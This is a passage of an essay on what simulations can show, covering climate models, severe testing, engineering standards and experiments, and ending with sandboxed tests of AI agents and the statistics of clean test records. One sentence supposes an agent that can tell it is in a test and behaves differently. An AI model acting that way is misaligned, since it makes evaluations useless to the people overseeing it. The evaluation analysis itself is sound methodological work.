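This is impressive evidence, though "consistent" is a lenient standard because, as with the bad thermometer, a wide interval makes it easier to pass. The projections also come from models that are now obsolete, so they are better evidence for the physics those models share with current ones than for any program in use today. And they concern only the global average. RealClimate concludes that the record should increase confidence that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". That seems fair for global temperature over the next few decades, but the record provides very little evidence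 about rainfall in a particular valley in 2090.

### What agreement between models is worth

Scientists have no observations of 2090, so they often compare climate models with one another. Two dozen models might all project more than two degrees of warming, for example. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Parker examined several arguments for treating such agreement as evidence and found the results "disappointing". None showed that a hypothesis is likely to be true when today's climate models agree on it. These models are the ones that research groups happen to have built. Nobody selected them to cover the range of plausible models, and the width of that range is unknown.

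Many climate models are also related to one another. In *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, Kuma (2023) traced the ancestry of 167 models and found 12 main families whose members share code or methods. In a summary of this research, the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024) reports that the three largest families make up about 70% of the models in the latest round of an international comparison project, up from 52% in the previous round. Giving less weight to models with many relatives lowers the average *climate sensitivity*, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, by about 0.25 degrees.

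However, models with a shared ancestor don't always give similar results. The six models descended from one built at Britain's Hadley Centre behave alike and have above-average sensitivity, but a family of 17 descended from an American model varies widely, partly because each modelling group tunes the shared components for itself.

Dethier argues in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling* that critics are wrong to blame a lack of independence, because agreement can support a hypothesis even if the models are far from independent. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of putting climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees if the true value is in that range, and a 40% chance if it isn't. One such result doubles the odds that the value is in the range. Two independent models that both give this result multiply the odds by four. If the second model is an exact copy of the first,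 the odds only double, so the copy neither adds to the first model's support nor reduces it.

Dethier uses a general formula for this. Write *E* for all the results together and *h* for the hypothesis:

P(*E* | *h*) / P(*E* | not *h*) = [*S*(*h*) / *S*(not *h*)] × (the product of the models' separate ratios)

Each *S* is the probability of getting all the results together, divided by what that probability would be if the models were independent. For the copied model, *S*(*h*) is 0.8/0.64, or 1.25, and *S*(not *h*) is 0.4/0.16, or 2.5. The bracket is therefore 0.5, which reduces the factor of four to two. Agreement becomes useless only if the bracket is small enough to cancel the separate ratios completely, or if the models are so bad that their results tend to support the wrong answer.

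Dethier argues that agreement among models can't help scientists choose between overlapping answers. Suppose every model gives a climate sensitivity between 2.5 and 4 degrees. All the results then fall within both 1.5 to 4.5 degrees and 2 to 5 degrees, so their agreement doesn't favor either range. Dethier argues that most of the interesting questions in current climate science involve this kind of choice.

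Dethier is right that related models can still provide some evidence, but in practice Dethier and Parker disagree less than they seem to. Both think that agreement between models won't by itself settle the questions scientists now most want to answer. Dethier's result also doesn't show how much agreement should raise the odds that the models are right. That depends on how likely the models are to be wrong together, which is very hard to estimate without data.

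Agreement between models is more informative when we know how they differ. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) describes a comparison of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts in detail, while the other divided the population into regions connected by travel and assumed that people mixed evenly within each one. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second had 5% to 10% more of the population infected. The detailed pattern of contacts therefore seems to affect the size of the epidemic but not when it peaks. However, both simulations started from the same conditions, so their agreement is not evidence that those conditions were right.

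### Would a false hypothesis have produced the same result?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that a result supports a hypothesis only if it comes from a *severe test*, one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. Parker (2008), in *Computer simulation through an error-statistical lens*, applied this idea to simulation. The modeller has to ask whether the simulation would have been unlikely to give this result if the hypothesis were false. Parker complained that much model evaluation was "little more than side-by-side comparisons" of output and data, with hardly any argument about what the comparisons showed, and wanted modellers to list the standard ways a simulation can go wrong and check for each of them.

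Suppose nobody has ever measured a cup of coffee without a lid. The accurate program, which ignores evaporation, predicts that the coffee will be 22.1 degrees above room temperature after ten minutes. Tables of evaporation rates suggest that including evaporation would lower this prediction by at most 5 degrees, and correcting all the other known errors could lower it by at most 2 more. If the coffee were less than 15 degrees above room temperature, the program's prediction would be over 7 degrees too high, which the modeller has good reason to rule out. The simulation is therefore a severe test of the claim that the coffee will be more than 15 degrees above room temperature, but a poor test of the claim that it will be more than 20 degrees above, because the program could easily print 22.1 for a cup that was really 18 degrees above.

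The old climate projections show the same difference. A model with the wrong sensitivity could still get the temperature right, as Mitchell's did, so the first comparison was not a severe test of sensitivity. The second comparison was more severe because it removed an error that could hide the error in sensitivity.

Severe testing is the most useful of these substitutes because it connects the evidence to a particular claim. It often leads to a more modest claim that the modeller can defend, such as "more than 15 degrees" instead of "22.1 degrees". But it can't protect against errors that nobody has thought to list, and these are more likely where there is little experience of the target.

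### Trusting a calculation that nobody can follow

Listing the possible errors is harder when nobody can see everything the program does. *The Multidimensional Epistemology of Computer Simulations* (Imbert, 2019) lists many sources of error, from physical interference flipping a single bit in the hardware to an algorithm that doesn't suit the computer running it.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term *epistemic opacity*. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible ever to know them all. A short program that prints a greeting need not be opaque to someone who understands the processor, but a climate simulation is essentially opaque to every human because nobody could live long enough to check all its steps.

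Julian Newman blames opacity on bad software engineering and argues that well-structured programs don't have it. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also produces opacity, because programmers deliberately hide the details of one part of a program from people working on another. Following Newman's advice will still make errors easier to find, but it won't reduce the time needed to check a trillion additions by hand.

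Durán and Formanek argue that a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, even if nobody can follow every step of the calculation. They call this view *computational reliabilism* and adapt it from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine, whose next cup will probably be good too.

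On Goldman's view, people don't need to show that the process is reliable, as long as it is. Durán and Formanek think this is too lenient for science, so they require scientists to give reasons for thinking a simulation reliable. They offer four grounds:

- verification and validation;
- robustness, or agreement between models that differ in known ways;
- a history of successes and failures with the same techniques;
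- expert knowledge.

These grounds may themselves need support. For example, a run of Schelling's segregation model is untrustworthy if the program meant to place the residents at random follows a hidden pattern. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of support ends.

The four grounds also differ in strength. Durán and Formanek regard verification and validation as strong, and expert knowledge on its own as rather weak, because experts can be idiosyncratic. Yet they also say that climate science has to rely more on expert knowledge, because validation data are scarce. This is a serious limitation of reliabilism. It explains very well why we can trust tomorrow's weather forecast, which follows thousands of earlier ones, but it has to rely most on its weakest ground where real instances are missing.

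Reliability also depends on the range of uses considered, as it did for Jane's weather forecasts. A simulation of an unprecedented event has no obvious set of similar cases to count.

The proposal to trust simulations as we trust testimony draws on Tyler Burge, who argued that we are *entitled* to rely on our senses, our memory and other people's word without first gathering evidence that they are reliable, provided nothing seems wrong. He extended this to computer-assisted proofs. Symons and Alvarado object that Burge's argument requires a "transparent conveyor", something that passes information on without changing it, and that a simulation full of approximations and tuned formulas doesn't do this. Johannes Lenhard and Uwe Küster add that simulations are often hard to reproduce, which makes them less stable than a transparent conveyor should be.

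Symons and Alvarado also reject the suggestion that we can simply trust the skill of the people who build simulations, because believers in a mechanical oracle may trust its keepers just as much. A theory of simulation therefore has to explain why the scientist's trust is better justified. Durán and Formanek can at least answer that the scientist has evidence of reliability and the believer has none, but this advantage is small when the evidence is weak.

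### More evidence for riskier decisions

Engineers have to decide whether to use a simulation even when the philosophical questions remain open. Several of their standards require more evidence when a mistake would do more harm.

NASA developed its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. A piece of insulating foam had hit the wing during launch, and engineers used a program called Crater to estimate the damage. The foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces in the tests behind the program, so Crater's track record came from a very different domain of application. Crater predicted deep damage, but the engineers discounted this, partly because it usually overestimated. The shuttle broke up on re-entry and all seven astronauts died.

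In the original 2008 version of NASA's standard, last revised as 7009B in 2024, analysts score a simulation from 0 to 4 on each of eight factors. For validation, a simulation gets a 1 for agreeing with simple reference cases, a 2 for agreeing on small component problems, a 3 for agreeing with experiments on the problem of interest, and a 4 for agreeing with data from the real system in operation. The other factors include the robustness of the results, the history of the model's use and the qualifications of the people involved, which are much like Durán and Formanek's last three grounds. Scoring the factors separately lets a decision-maker see when a simulation has excellent code but almost no validation.

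The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for medical devices, in 2018. Under this standard, a company first states the question it wants to answer and the *context of use*, which is exactly what the simulation will contribute to the answer. The company then rates the *model risk*, which combines how much the simulation influences the decision with how much harm a wrong decision could do. The model risk determines how rigorous each kind of evidence should be.

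Take a small pump that moves a patient's blood. A fast rotor can tear red blood cells apart, so the company simulates the flow and estimates the damage. The table shows how it might treat the same program in two contexts of use. (The details are illustrative.)

| | Pump for a few hours of surgery | Pump for weeks of heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the simulation | Choose the worst speed for a laboratory test with blood | Show that damage is acceptable at speeds nobody has tested |
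| Influence on the decision | Low, because the laboratory test decides | High |
| Harm from a wrong answer | Moderate, because staff are watching and can change the pump | Severe |
| Solution verification | Compare two grids | Report an error band from at least three grids |
| Validation | Measure the flow in a simplified pump | Measure flow and blood damage in several real pumps over a range of speeds |

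The company then gathers the evidence and judges whether it is good enough. It also has to argue that the validation tests are relevant to the context of use, since animal blood circulating through a laboratory loop for six hours is not the same as a sick person's blood passing through the pump for a month. If the evidence falls short, the company can collect more, improve the model, restrict the pump to conditions it has tested, or add laboratory tests to rely less on the simulation.

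The US Food and Drug Administration recommends a similar approach in its 2023 guidance on computational models used in applications to market medical devices. It recognises several kinds of evidence, including laboratory tests, data from living subjects and arguments that the model's equations and assumptions are plausible. It also distinguishes calibration evidence from validation evidence. The guidance covers models based on physics or other known mechanisms and excludes stand-alone machine-learning models.

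These standards make it harder to hide a lack of data behind a sophisticated program, but choosing the level of risk and the matching evidence still takes judgement. They also work best when decision-makers can withhold approval, as when a regulator keeps a pump off the market until somebody tests it properly. Governments can't wait for validated climate models in the same way, because the climate keeps changing in the meantime and doing nothing about emissions is also a decision that relies on a prediction. For them, a severe test of a modest claim, such as a lower limit on future warming, may be more useful than a precise forecast that nobody can check.

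## What does a test on the real thing give that a simulation cannot?

When the modeller put a thermometer in the open cup, the coffee was about three degrees cooler than the program had calculated, most likely because the model left out evaporation. Evaporation cools real coffee even if nobody has programmed it into the simulation. This suggests that a test on the real thing has an advantage over any simulation, but philosophers disagree about whether it does and where the advantage would come from.

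Experimenters often work on something other than what they want to know about, as Mendel did when he bred peas to learn about heredity in general. Nigel Gilbert and Klaus Troitzsch's 1999 textbook gives the simplest explanation of how experiments differ from simulations, which is that an experimenter controls the actual object of interest, while a simulator experiments with a model of it. That explanation doesn't fit experiments like Mendel's. Winsberg (2009), in *A tale of two methods*, imagines two physicists who want to understand the jets of gas that form near black holes. One sends shock waves through a tank of fluid, and the other runs a program based on the theory of fluids. Neither studies a jet directly, so both need an argument that their results apply to one. Philosophers call this the problem of *external validity*.

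### The same stuff

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2002 that experiments and simulations rely on different kinds of resemblance to their targets. An experimental sample has a *material similarity* to the target, because it is made of the same stuff and the same causes act in it. A simulation has only a *formal similarity*, because it shares an abstract pattern with the target. The tank contains a real fluid that flows, as the jet does, while the computer contains silicon and wire. Mary Morgan concluded that experiments justify stronger claims about the world than simulations do, a view that Parke calls the *materiality thesis*.

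Winsberg objects that a simulation can share a material with its target without anyone calling it an experiment on that target. Engineers often simulate silicon devices on computers with silicon processors, and the program would run just as well on a gallium arsenide processor. Formal similarity is no clearer, because any two complicated objects have some pattern in common. It holds between scientists' models of two objects, such as a dumb hole and a black hole, rather than between the objects themselves.

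Parker (2009), in *Does matter really matter?*, also challenges the emphasis on material. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parker holds that the value of an experiment or a simulation depends on whether the thing studied resembles the target in the respects relevant to the question. Parker and Winsberg both think a simulation can do better than an experiment when the background knowledge is good. For example, a program that calculates the planets' orbits from Newton's laws is a better guide to those orbits than almost any experiment. A laboratory model built from real rock and gas would be nearly useless for this purpose, even though it had the right materials.

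Parke adds a case in which researchers used one sample to learn about several kinds of organism. In 1988, Richard Lenski's research group founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single cell and left them to evolve in flasks. After 10,000 generations, the mutation rate in three of them had risen about a hundredfold, and researchers inferred that the same might happen in disease-causing bacteria such as *Salmonella*. They also saw average cell size grow in sudden steps, and suggested that a similar process might explain some sudden changes in the fossil record. Both inferences came from the same experiment, but *E. coli* is much more like *Salmonella* than like the organisms in the fossil record, so what a sample is made of can't settle how far its results extend.

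Winsberg argues that experiments and simulations differ in what researchers have to trust. The physicist with the tank can argue that the tank and the jet are the same kind of system, while the physicist with the computer has to trust principles for building models of jets. Those principles come from theory, physical intuition and computational tricks that have worked before. Winsberg thinks neither argument is always stronger, but he accepts that experiments come first, because scientists trust such principles only after testing them against experiments and observations.

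### What the results are about

Peschard (2010), in *Is Simulation an Epistemic Substitute for Experimentation?*, thinks that this discussion misidentifies the target of an experiment. Researchers who give a drug to rats may hope to help human patients, but they report results about rats. Peschard calls the patients the *epistemic motivation* for the study and the rats its target. On this view, experimenters usually manipulate their target, whereas researchers who simulate a storm manipulate a computer and report findings about the storm.

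Some experiments are meant to teach us about more than the things manipulated. Psychologists who give a reasoning puzzle to a few volunteers, for example, want to know how people in general reason. But the volunteers are a *representative* part of the population being studied, while a program is a *representation* of its target. Peschard takes this distinction from Morgan.

The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that this is largely a matter of labels, since one could equally call the computer the target of a storm simulation and the storm its motivation. That is fair, but one of Peschard's own examples shows a difference that doesn't depend on labels. When a fluid flows past a cylinder fast enough, it sheds a regular train of vortices. When experimenters measured how the shedding frequency changed with the speed of the flow, some found a continuous relationship and others found one with breaks,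 and the controversy lasted thirty years. A simulation gave the continuous version, but its programmers had treated the cylinder as infinitely long, and experimenters eventually identified a factor that contradicted this assumption.

The simulation was useful because anyone who trusted its basic equations could infer that the breaks came from something missing from the model. As Peschard puts it, a simulation can show only how a system would behave if only the factors in the model mattered. The real flow contained the missing factor even before anyone knew what it was.

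### Rutherford's gold foil

Sherrilyn Roush (2017), in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, develops the same idea more precisely. Roush agrees with the critics that the materiality thesis is false, but argues experiments still have an advantage under certain conditions.

The main example is a series of experiments that Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden began in 1909. They fired alpha particles at very thin gold foil to see how it would scatter them, and recorded where the particles landed by watching for flashes on a screen. Most went through, but a few came almost straight back. Ernest Rutherford explained this in 1911 by proposing that an atom has a tiny, dense, charged nucleus.

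Physicists already knew that an alpha particle was a helium atom without its electrons, positively charged and with thousands of times the mass of an electron. They also knew that atoms contained negative electrons but were neutral overall, so atoms had to contain positive charge too, but they didn't know where it was. In J. J. Thomson's "plum-pudding" model, the leading account at the time, it was spread evenly through the whole atom.

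A programmer in 1909 with the same knowledge as Geiger and Marsden and unlimited computing power could give simulated alpha particles the right mass, charge and speed, and make them obey the known law of force between charges. But to simulate a gold atom, the programmer would have to specify where its positive charge is. Geiger and Marsden didn't have to specify this because they used real gold, whose atoms scattered the particles according to how their charge was actually arranged.

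A rough calculation with modern figures shows how much depends on the programmer's choice. Suppose the positive charge in a gold atom fills a ball with a radius of *R* picometres (trillionths of a metre), and ignore the electrons. The repulsion then creates an energy barrier that is highest at the centre of the ball. In millions of electronvolts, a unit of energy, its height is about

barrier = 0.34 / *R*

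An alpha particle with 5 million electronvolts of energy that heads straight for the centre will get through a barrier lower than its energy and bounce back from a higher one.

| Assumed radius of the positive charge (picometres) | Barrier (millions of electronvolts) | What the simulated particle does |
|---|---|---|
| 140 (the whole atom) | 0.0024 | Passes through |
| 1 | 0.34 | Passes through |
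| 0.05 | 6.8 | Bounces back |
| 0.007 (roughly the real nucleus) | 49 | Bounces back |

In a simulation of alpha particles hitting gold foil, particles bounce back only if the programmer gives the atom a nucleus instead of Thomson's spread-out positive charge. The result therefore follows from the assumption in question. Trying every radius for the positive charge would show what each hypothesis implies, which is the kind of work Thomson and Rutherford did on paper, but it would not show which radius is true of gold.

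The programmer could also adjust the radius until the output matched measurements. *Simulation and Calibration* (2021) argues that calibration changes what we can learn from a simulation, and that comparisons with experiments should take this into account. That seems right in general, but here the programmer would be calibrating against the results of the experiment that the simulation was meant to replace.

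Geiger and Marsden answered their question about how gold foil scatters particles without assuming anything about where the atom's charge was, so physicists could use the answer to test both Thomson's model and Rutherford's. The experiment did not settle the structure of the atom by itself. Roush points out that Thomson's model could have explained the returning particles if the whole atom were extremely small, and nobody had yet measured its radius. Other physicists largely ignored Rutherford's paper at first.

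### The conditions

Guala's name for what Geiger and Marsden did is *black-boxing*, which means using a sample without modelling its inner workings. Roush sets out when this gives an experimenter an advantage. The claim is not that every experiment beats every simulation, since a clumsy experiment on one question may well be worth less than a good simulation on another. The comparison has to be fair:

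- Both studies address the same definite question about the actual world.
- Both researchers start with the same background knowledge.
- Both have the skill and equipment they need.

Given a fair comparison, Roush argues, the experiment is superior if two further things are true:

- The answer depends on some feature of the world that nobody knows, and that nobody needs to know in order to tell that the experiment has answered the question.
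- The sample and the target belong to the same kind, and belonging to that kind is a good reason to expect them to share the unknown feature.

The argument depends mainly on the requirement that the simulator and the experimenter start with equal knowledge. A programmer today could easily reproduce Geiger and Marsden's results, but only because physicists have since learned about the nucleus. To get the same answer, someone running a simulation always needs to know more than the experimenter did, which is why Roush describes simulation as "always one step behind".

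Roush's argument doesn't depend on experiments revealing things nobody has thought of, which people sometimes give as the reason experiments are valuable. (Simulations can surprise people too.) Physicists in 1909 knew that they didn't know where the positive charge was, but knowing this would not have helped them write the program.

### Why the kind matters more than the material

Having the same material is not a good enough reason to expect a sample to share a feature that nobody has identified. A rubber ball and a rubber tyre behave very differently, and all gold atoms could contain the same amount of positive charge but arrange it differently.

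Geiger and Marsden could generalise from their foil because they had good reason to believe that gold is a *natural kind*, a group whose members resemble one another in more than the features used to pick them out. Chemical elements are the best examples. Scientists think that, apart from differences between isotopes, all atoms of an element share every property that doesn't depend on their surroundings.

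Roush also uses the example of jade, a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Someone who wants to estimate the density of green jadeite, and has only lavender jadeite and green nephrite, should weigh the lavender jadeite, even though the green nephrite looks more like green jadeite.

The kind can be artificial. Testers drive on a few tyres of a particular model and publish ratings for all of them, even if the recipe for the rubber is a trade secret. They can do this because the factory makes every tyre of that model in the same way. (An AI model is also a manufactured thing that people can copy, so the argument bears on how to test one.)

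The kind also has to suit the question. Two people's livers may respond differently to the same drug, so researchers may need a narrower kind than "human", such as men aged 40 to 55 with hepatitis. Sometimes a broad kind is enough. Toxicologists have sometimes drawn conclusions about people from mice on the grounds that both are mammals, although critics dispute how well this works.

Roush's argument is most open to objection where it relies on a sample and a target sharing an unknown feature, because nobody can check this directly. The evidence has to be indirect, such as a long record of gold samples behaving alike, and it is excellent for gold but much weaker for mice. Experimenters don't have to model the unknown feature, but they risk choosing the wrong kind of sample.

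### When nothing relevant is unknown

Given these conditions, the solar system does not seem to be a counterexample. Astronomers know the planets' masses, positions and laws of motion well enough to calculate their orbits, so no important unknown remains for an experiment to include. Roush accepts that a simulation is as good as an experiment in this case. An experiment may still be worth doing as a check, because people can know enough without being sure that they do.

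Protein folding falls between the planets and the gold foil. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and simulations can follow the process in more detail than current experiments can. Scientists know a lot about the individual atoms but less about the combined forces in a long chain surrounded by water. They fill the gap with approximations and test each new version against things they can measure, such as how fast a protein folds and its final shape. According to Roush, these researchers don't doubt that watching a real protein fold, atom by atom, would give better evidence than a simulation. The right forces would be present in the real protein without anyone having to work them out. Scientists might one day trust a simulation just as much, but only after experiments had confirmed it on every feature that mattered.

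Simulations can sometimes show that an unknown quantity doesn't matter. If a program gives the same answer for every plausible value of the quantity, the experimenter gains nothing by having the true value in the sample. In the gold example, someone who knew only that the charge filled a ball with a radius of at least one picometre could be sure that the particle would pass through. But this works only for unknowns that somebody has thought to vary, and only if the range considered plausible includes the true value.

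### Experiments that are impossible or misleading

Parker and Winsberg point out that simulations of the weather and of black holes can be better than the experiments scientists can do, even when those experiments use materials more like those of the system being studied. Roush replies that this doesn't count against experiments that are currently impossible. If someone could experiment on an actual black hole, the result would be better evidence than a simulation based on the same knowledge.

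The reply is correct, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the available studies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Petersen's 2012 judgement that, for certain climate questions, complex simulations run on the Dutch national supercomputer were more reliable than any of the sparse experimental or observational results. Roush's argument gives no reason to prefer a poor experiment in such a case. A tank of water and the atmosphere are both fluids, but that is no reason to expect the tank to share the unknown behaviour of clouds.

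A real test includes the effects of unknown factors only if those factors are at work under the test conditions. The modeller's first readings came from real coffee in a real cup, but the lid was on, so they could not show how much heat an open cup would lose.

Roush thinks the advantage of experiments over simulations should affect decisions about which experiments remain possible. Since the eradication of smallpox in 1980, people have repeatedly proposed destroying the last official stocks of the virus. Studies have identified medically useful research that would be impossible without these stocks, because nobody knows enough about the virus to simulate it. A computer model would therefore not make up for their loss, though governments might still have reason to destroy them, since the virus could escape or be stolen.

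At a conference in Tokyo in 1960, the meteorologist George Platzman suggested that computers were suitable for studying systems whose workings people understand fairly well, and that laboratory experiments were very effective for systems they don't. The title of a 2011 paper by Eckhart Arnold, *Tools for Evaluating the Consequences of Prior Knowledge, but no Experiments*, puts the limits of simulation more bluntly.

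A simulation can therefore replace a test on the real thing only for factors that people understand well enough to write down, and only if they have good reason to think that whatever they left out makes little difference. The coffee program can replace a test on a cup with a lid, because Newton's law covers nearly all the heat it loses. An open cup also loses heat by evaporation, so the program can't replace a test on one until somebody has measured the evaporation and added it.

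## Which parts of a sandboxed AI test are real and which are simulated?

An AI *agent* is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by editing files or filling in web forms. Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refunds. To find its faults without risking real customers' money, the developers first run it in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment where an AI system can act without affecting outside systems. They fill the sandbox with invented orders and a refund tool that moves no money, and they use a second language model to play the customers. Together, these make up the *simulated environment*.

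A test like this is part experiment and part simulation.

| Part of the test | In the refund example | Real or simulated? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that training produced) | The same file that the shop will use | Real |
| Surrounding software and prompts | The shop's own instructions, memory and code for turning the model's text into actions | Real, if the shop keeps them unchanged |
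| Tools | A refund function that always answers at once | Simulated |
| Files and websites | Invented orders on a copy of the shop's website | The orders are simulated, the website's code is real |
| Users | A language model playing customers | Simulated |
| Time and cost | Short conversations with no money at stake | Simulated or missing |
| Grader | A program that checks the order database afterwards | A measuring instrument |

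The *grader* determines whether the agent passed. Like the thermometer in the coffee example, it is a measuring instrument and can be faulty.

A program that simulates coffee contains no coffee, but a sandboxed AI test contains the actual AI model. A copy of the weights is another instance of the same model, so testers who run it are observing what the model does rather than calculating what it would do.

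### A real controller with a simulated plant

Engineers have long tested control systems in the same way. *Real-Time Simulation in Real-Time Systems* (2019) describes *hardware-in-the-loop* tests, which connect a physical controller to a running simulation of the "plant", the system it controls. Mitsubishi designed motor drives this way, with real controllers and a simulated motor. *Simulation Credibility Assessment Methodology with FPGA-based Hardware-in-the-loop Platform* (2019) describes a similar platform for systems such as autopilots. In theory, the platform can simulate any situation if somebody has modelled everything necessary, including the sensors, surroundings, noise and faults.

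The refund agent is the controller and the shop is the plant. Because the agent is real, the testers get the advantage that Roush described for experiments, and can see how it responds to an angry customer without knowing how the network works. But the developers chose what the simulated customers want and how the simulated refund tool behaves, so both need validating against real customers and the real tool. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) includes a "real controller coupled to unvalidated plant model" in a table of common failures.

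Other tests put real users in simulated situations. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a sandbox in which thousands of people use an AI system as they normally would, but in stand-in scenarios that limit the risk to them. Evaluators then don't have to show that simulated users write like real ones, but it is still an open question whether someone pretending to be owed a refund argues as hard as someone who really is owed one.

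### When the system under test is not the deployed one

The *system under test* is the AI model together with the software, prompts and settings it runs with during the test. Using the right weights does not guarantee that this system matches the one customers will meet. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, describe many ways in which the same model can behave differently:

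- Different inference engines, the programs that run a model, can produce different outputs from identical weights and inputs. In a long task, one small difference can change the next action and everything after it.
- A provider's safety filter may reject a request before the model has a chance to answer. A test that records only final answers will count this as the model's failure.
- When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in, the surrounding software has to drop or summarise part of it. The refund agent may succeed or fail depending on whether the order number survives.

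Suppose the shop tests its agent in March with an empty memory. By June the provider has updated the model, a developer has added a tool for issuing vouchers, and the memory holds notes on thousands of customers. The March test was run on a similar but different agent, so anyone who applies its results to the June agent has to argue that the two are alike in the relevant ways, as toxicologists do when they reason from mice to people.

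Zhu and colleagues want testers to state exactly what they are comparing. If two models score 62 and 58 with the same surrounding software, the result favours the first model in that set-up. If each model has its own tuned software, the scores compare two complete systems rather than the models alone. The shop should test the complete system because that is what it will deploy.

### It can, it often does, it never will

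How much validation the simulated parts need depends on the claim. The least demanding claim is that the agent *can* do something, since one genuine success may be enough to show it. If an agent finds a security flaw in a copy of the web server software that the shop uses, the shop's own server has the same flaw. It hardly matters that the sandbox had no customers, because the agent worked on the real software. But if the agent talks a simulated customer into accepting a voucher, we have learned only that it can persuade that simulation.

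According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a harmful output that testers can reproduce multiplies the odds that the model is capable of it by 1/*ε*, where *ε* is the test procedure's false-positive probability. With a 1% false-positive rate, the odds rise a hundredfold. Failing to produce the output barely changes the odds when the behaviour is rare, because a different prompt might have worked.

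A test can show *how often* an agent does something only if its environment is representative. Suppose the refund agent settles 95% of simple requests and 60% of complicated ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a success rate of 77.5%, but the same agent's true rate would be 88% if four in five real requests were simple, and 67% if only one in five were.

Test designers rarely know the right mix of requests. Kaur compared two well-known collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real messages, which is a reason not to treat test scores as rates that would hold in ordinary use. The result doesn't show that the prompts are unlike real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

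The hardest claim to support is that the agent *will not* do something, such as refund an order that nobody placed. The test has to cover the situations in which the agent might do it, and the agent has to behave as well in the real shop as it did in the test. If a system passes a simulated test for some property and then fails on that property in deployment, the pass was a *false clearance*.

### What a clean record proves

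Suppose the agent gets through 300 simulated conversations without a single wrongful refund. If its failure rate in such conversations is *p*, and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials with no failures, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. By the same rule, Kaur calculates a limit of 0.57% for no failures in 520 prompts and 0.14% for none in 2,100. Very small samples need the exact formula. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a test of an AI evaluation method produced no false positives among 20 independent components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-positive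 rate.

Doctors use the same rule for side effects. When researchers report that a drug caused no serious harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. The shop should likewise ask whether its grader would have detected a wrongful refund.

A low limit on the failure rate can still allow many failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the expected number of uses, so a 1% rate over a million conversations means 10,000 failures. The count also depends on whether "failure" means only harmful answers or includes gibberish.

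The trials also have to be independent, and in agent tests they often aren't. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls a single test with defined inputs and success criteria a task, and each attempt at it a trial. Ten trials on each of 50 tasks make 500 trials, but an agent that handles a task safely once will probably do so again. Kaur gives a standard correction, in which *m* is the number of trials in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between them:

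effective number of trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.1, the 500 trials are equivalent to about 263 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.6% to roughly 1.1%. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 91, and the limit rises to roughly 3.3%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation. If an expert attacks the agent with a hundred messages, they count as one trial because each is based on the last reply.

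Even with independent trials, the limit applies only to conversations like those in the simulation. Suppose that 2% of real customers do something that no simulated customer does, such as sending a photograph of a receipt, and that the agent behaves in the shop exactly as it did in the sandbox with everyone else. Write *q* for its failure rate with the 2%:

real failure rate = 0.98*p* + 0.02*q*

The test provides no information about *q*, which could be as high as 100%.

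| Clean simulated trials | Limit on *p* | Highest real failure rate compatible with that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2.98% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2.01% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 2.00% |

The last 270,000 trials add almost nothing. Extra trials are like the shorter time steps in the coffee program, which removed the numerical error but could not put evaporation into the model. The shop also has to look at what real customers send to learn that the missing share is 2%, because the sandbox can't show it. The assumption about the other 98% may be wrong too, for instance if the agent can tell that it is in a test. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the test to the deployment, a clean record puts no upper limit on the real failure rate.

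Kaur nevertheless rejects the view that clean records are nearly worthless. Suppose a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A clean run of 520 prompts shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same run shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. Clean records are therefore good evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones, which may be the ones that matter most.

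### Where the simulation and the world differ

Researchers have not agreed on how to describe the differences between a simulated environment and the real one. In *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, Liu and David (2026) use the robotics term *reality gap* for a mismatch between a simulation's predictions and what people observe. They point out that simulated data tend to lack the noise and rare events of real life, and that adding artificial noise seldom makes up for this.

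Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, measure the gap as the score in simulation minus the score on the same measure in the real environment. They trace it to four sources, also borrowed from robotics:

- *Observation*: the agent sees different things. Real customers make typing errors and write in other languages.
- *Action*: the agent has different options. The real shop may have two refund tools with almost the same name.
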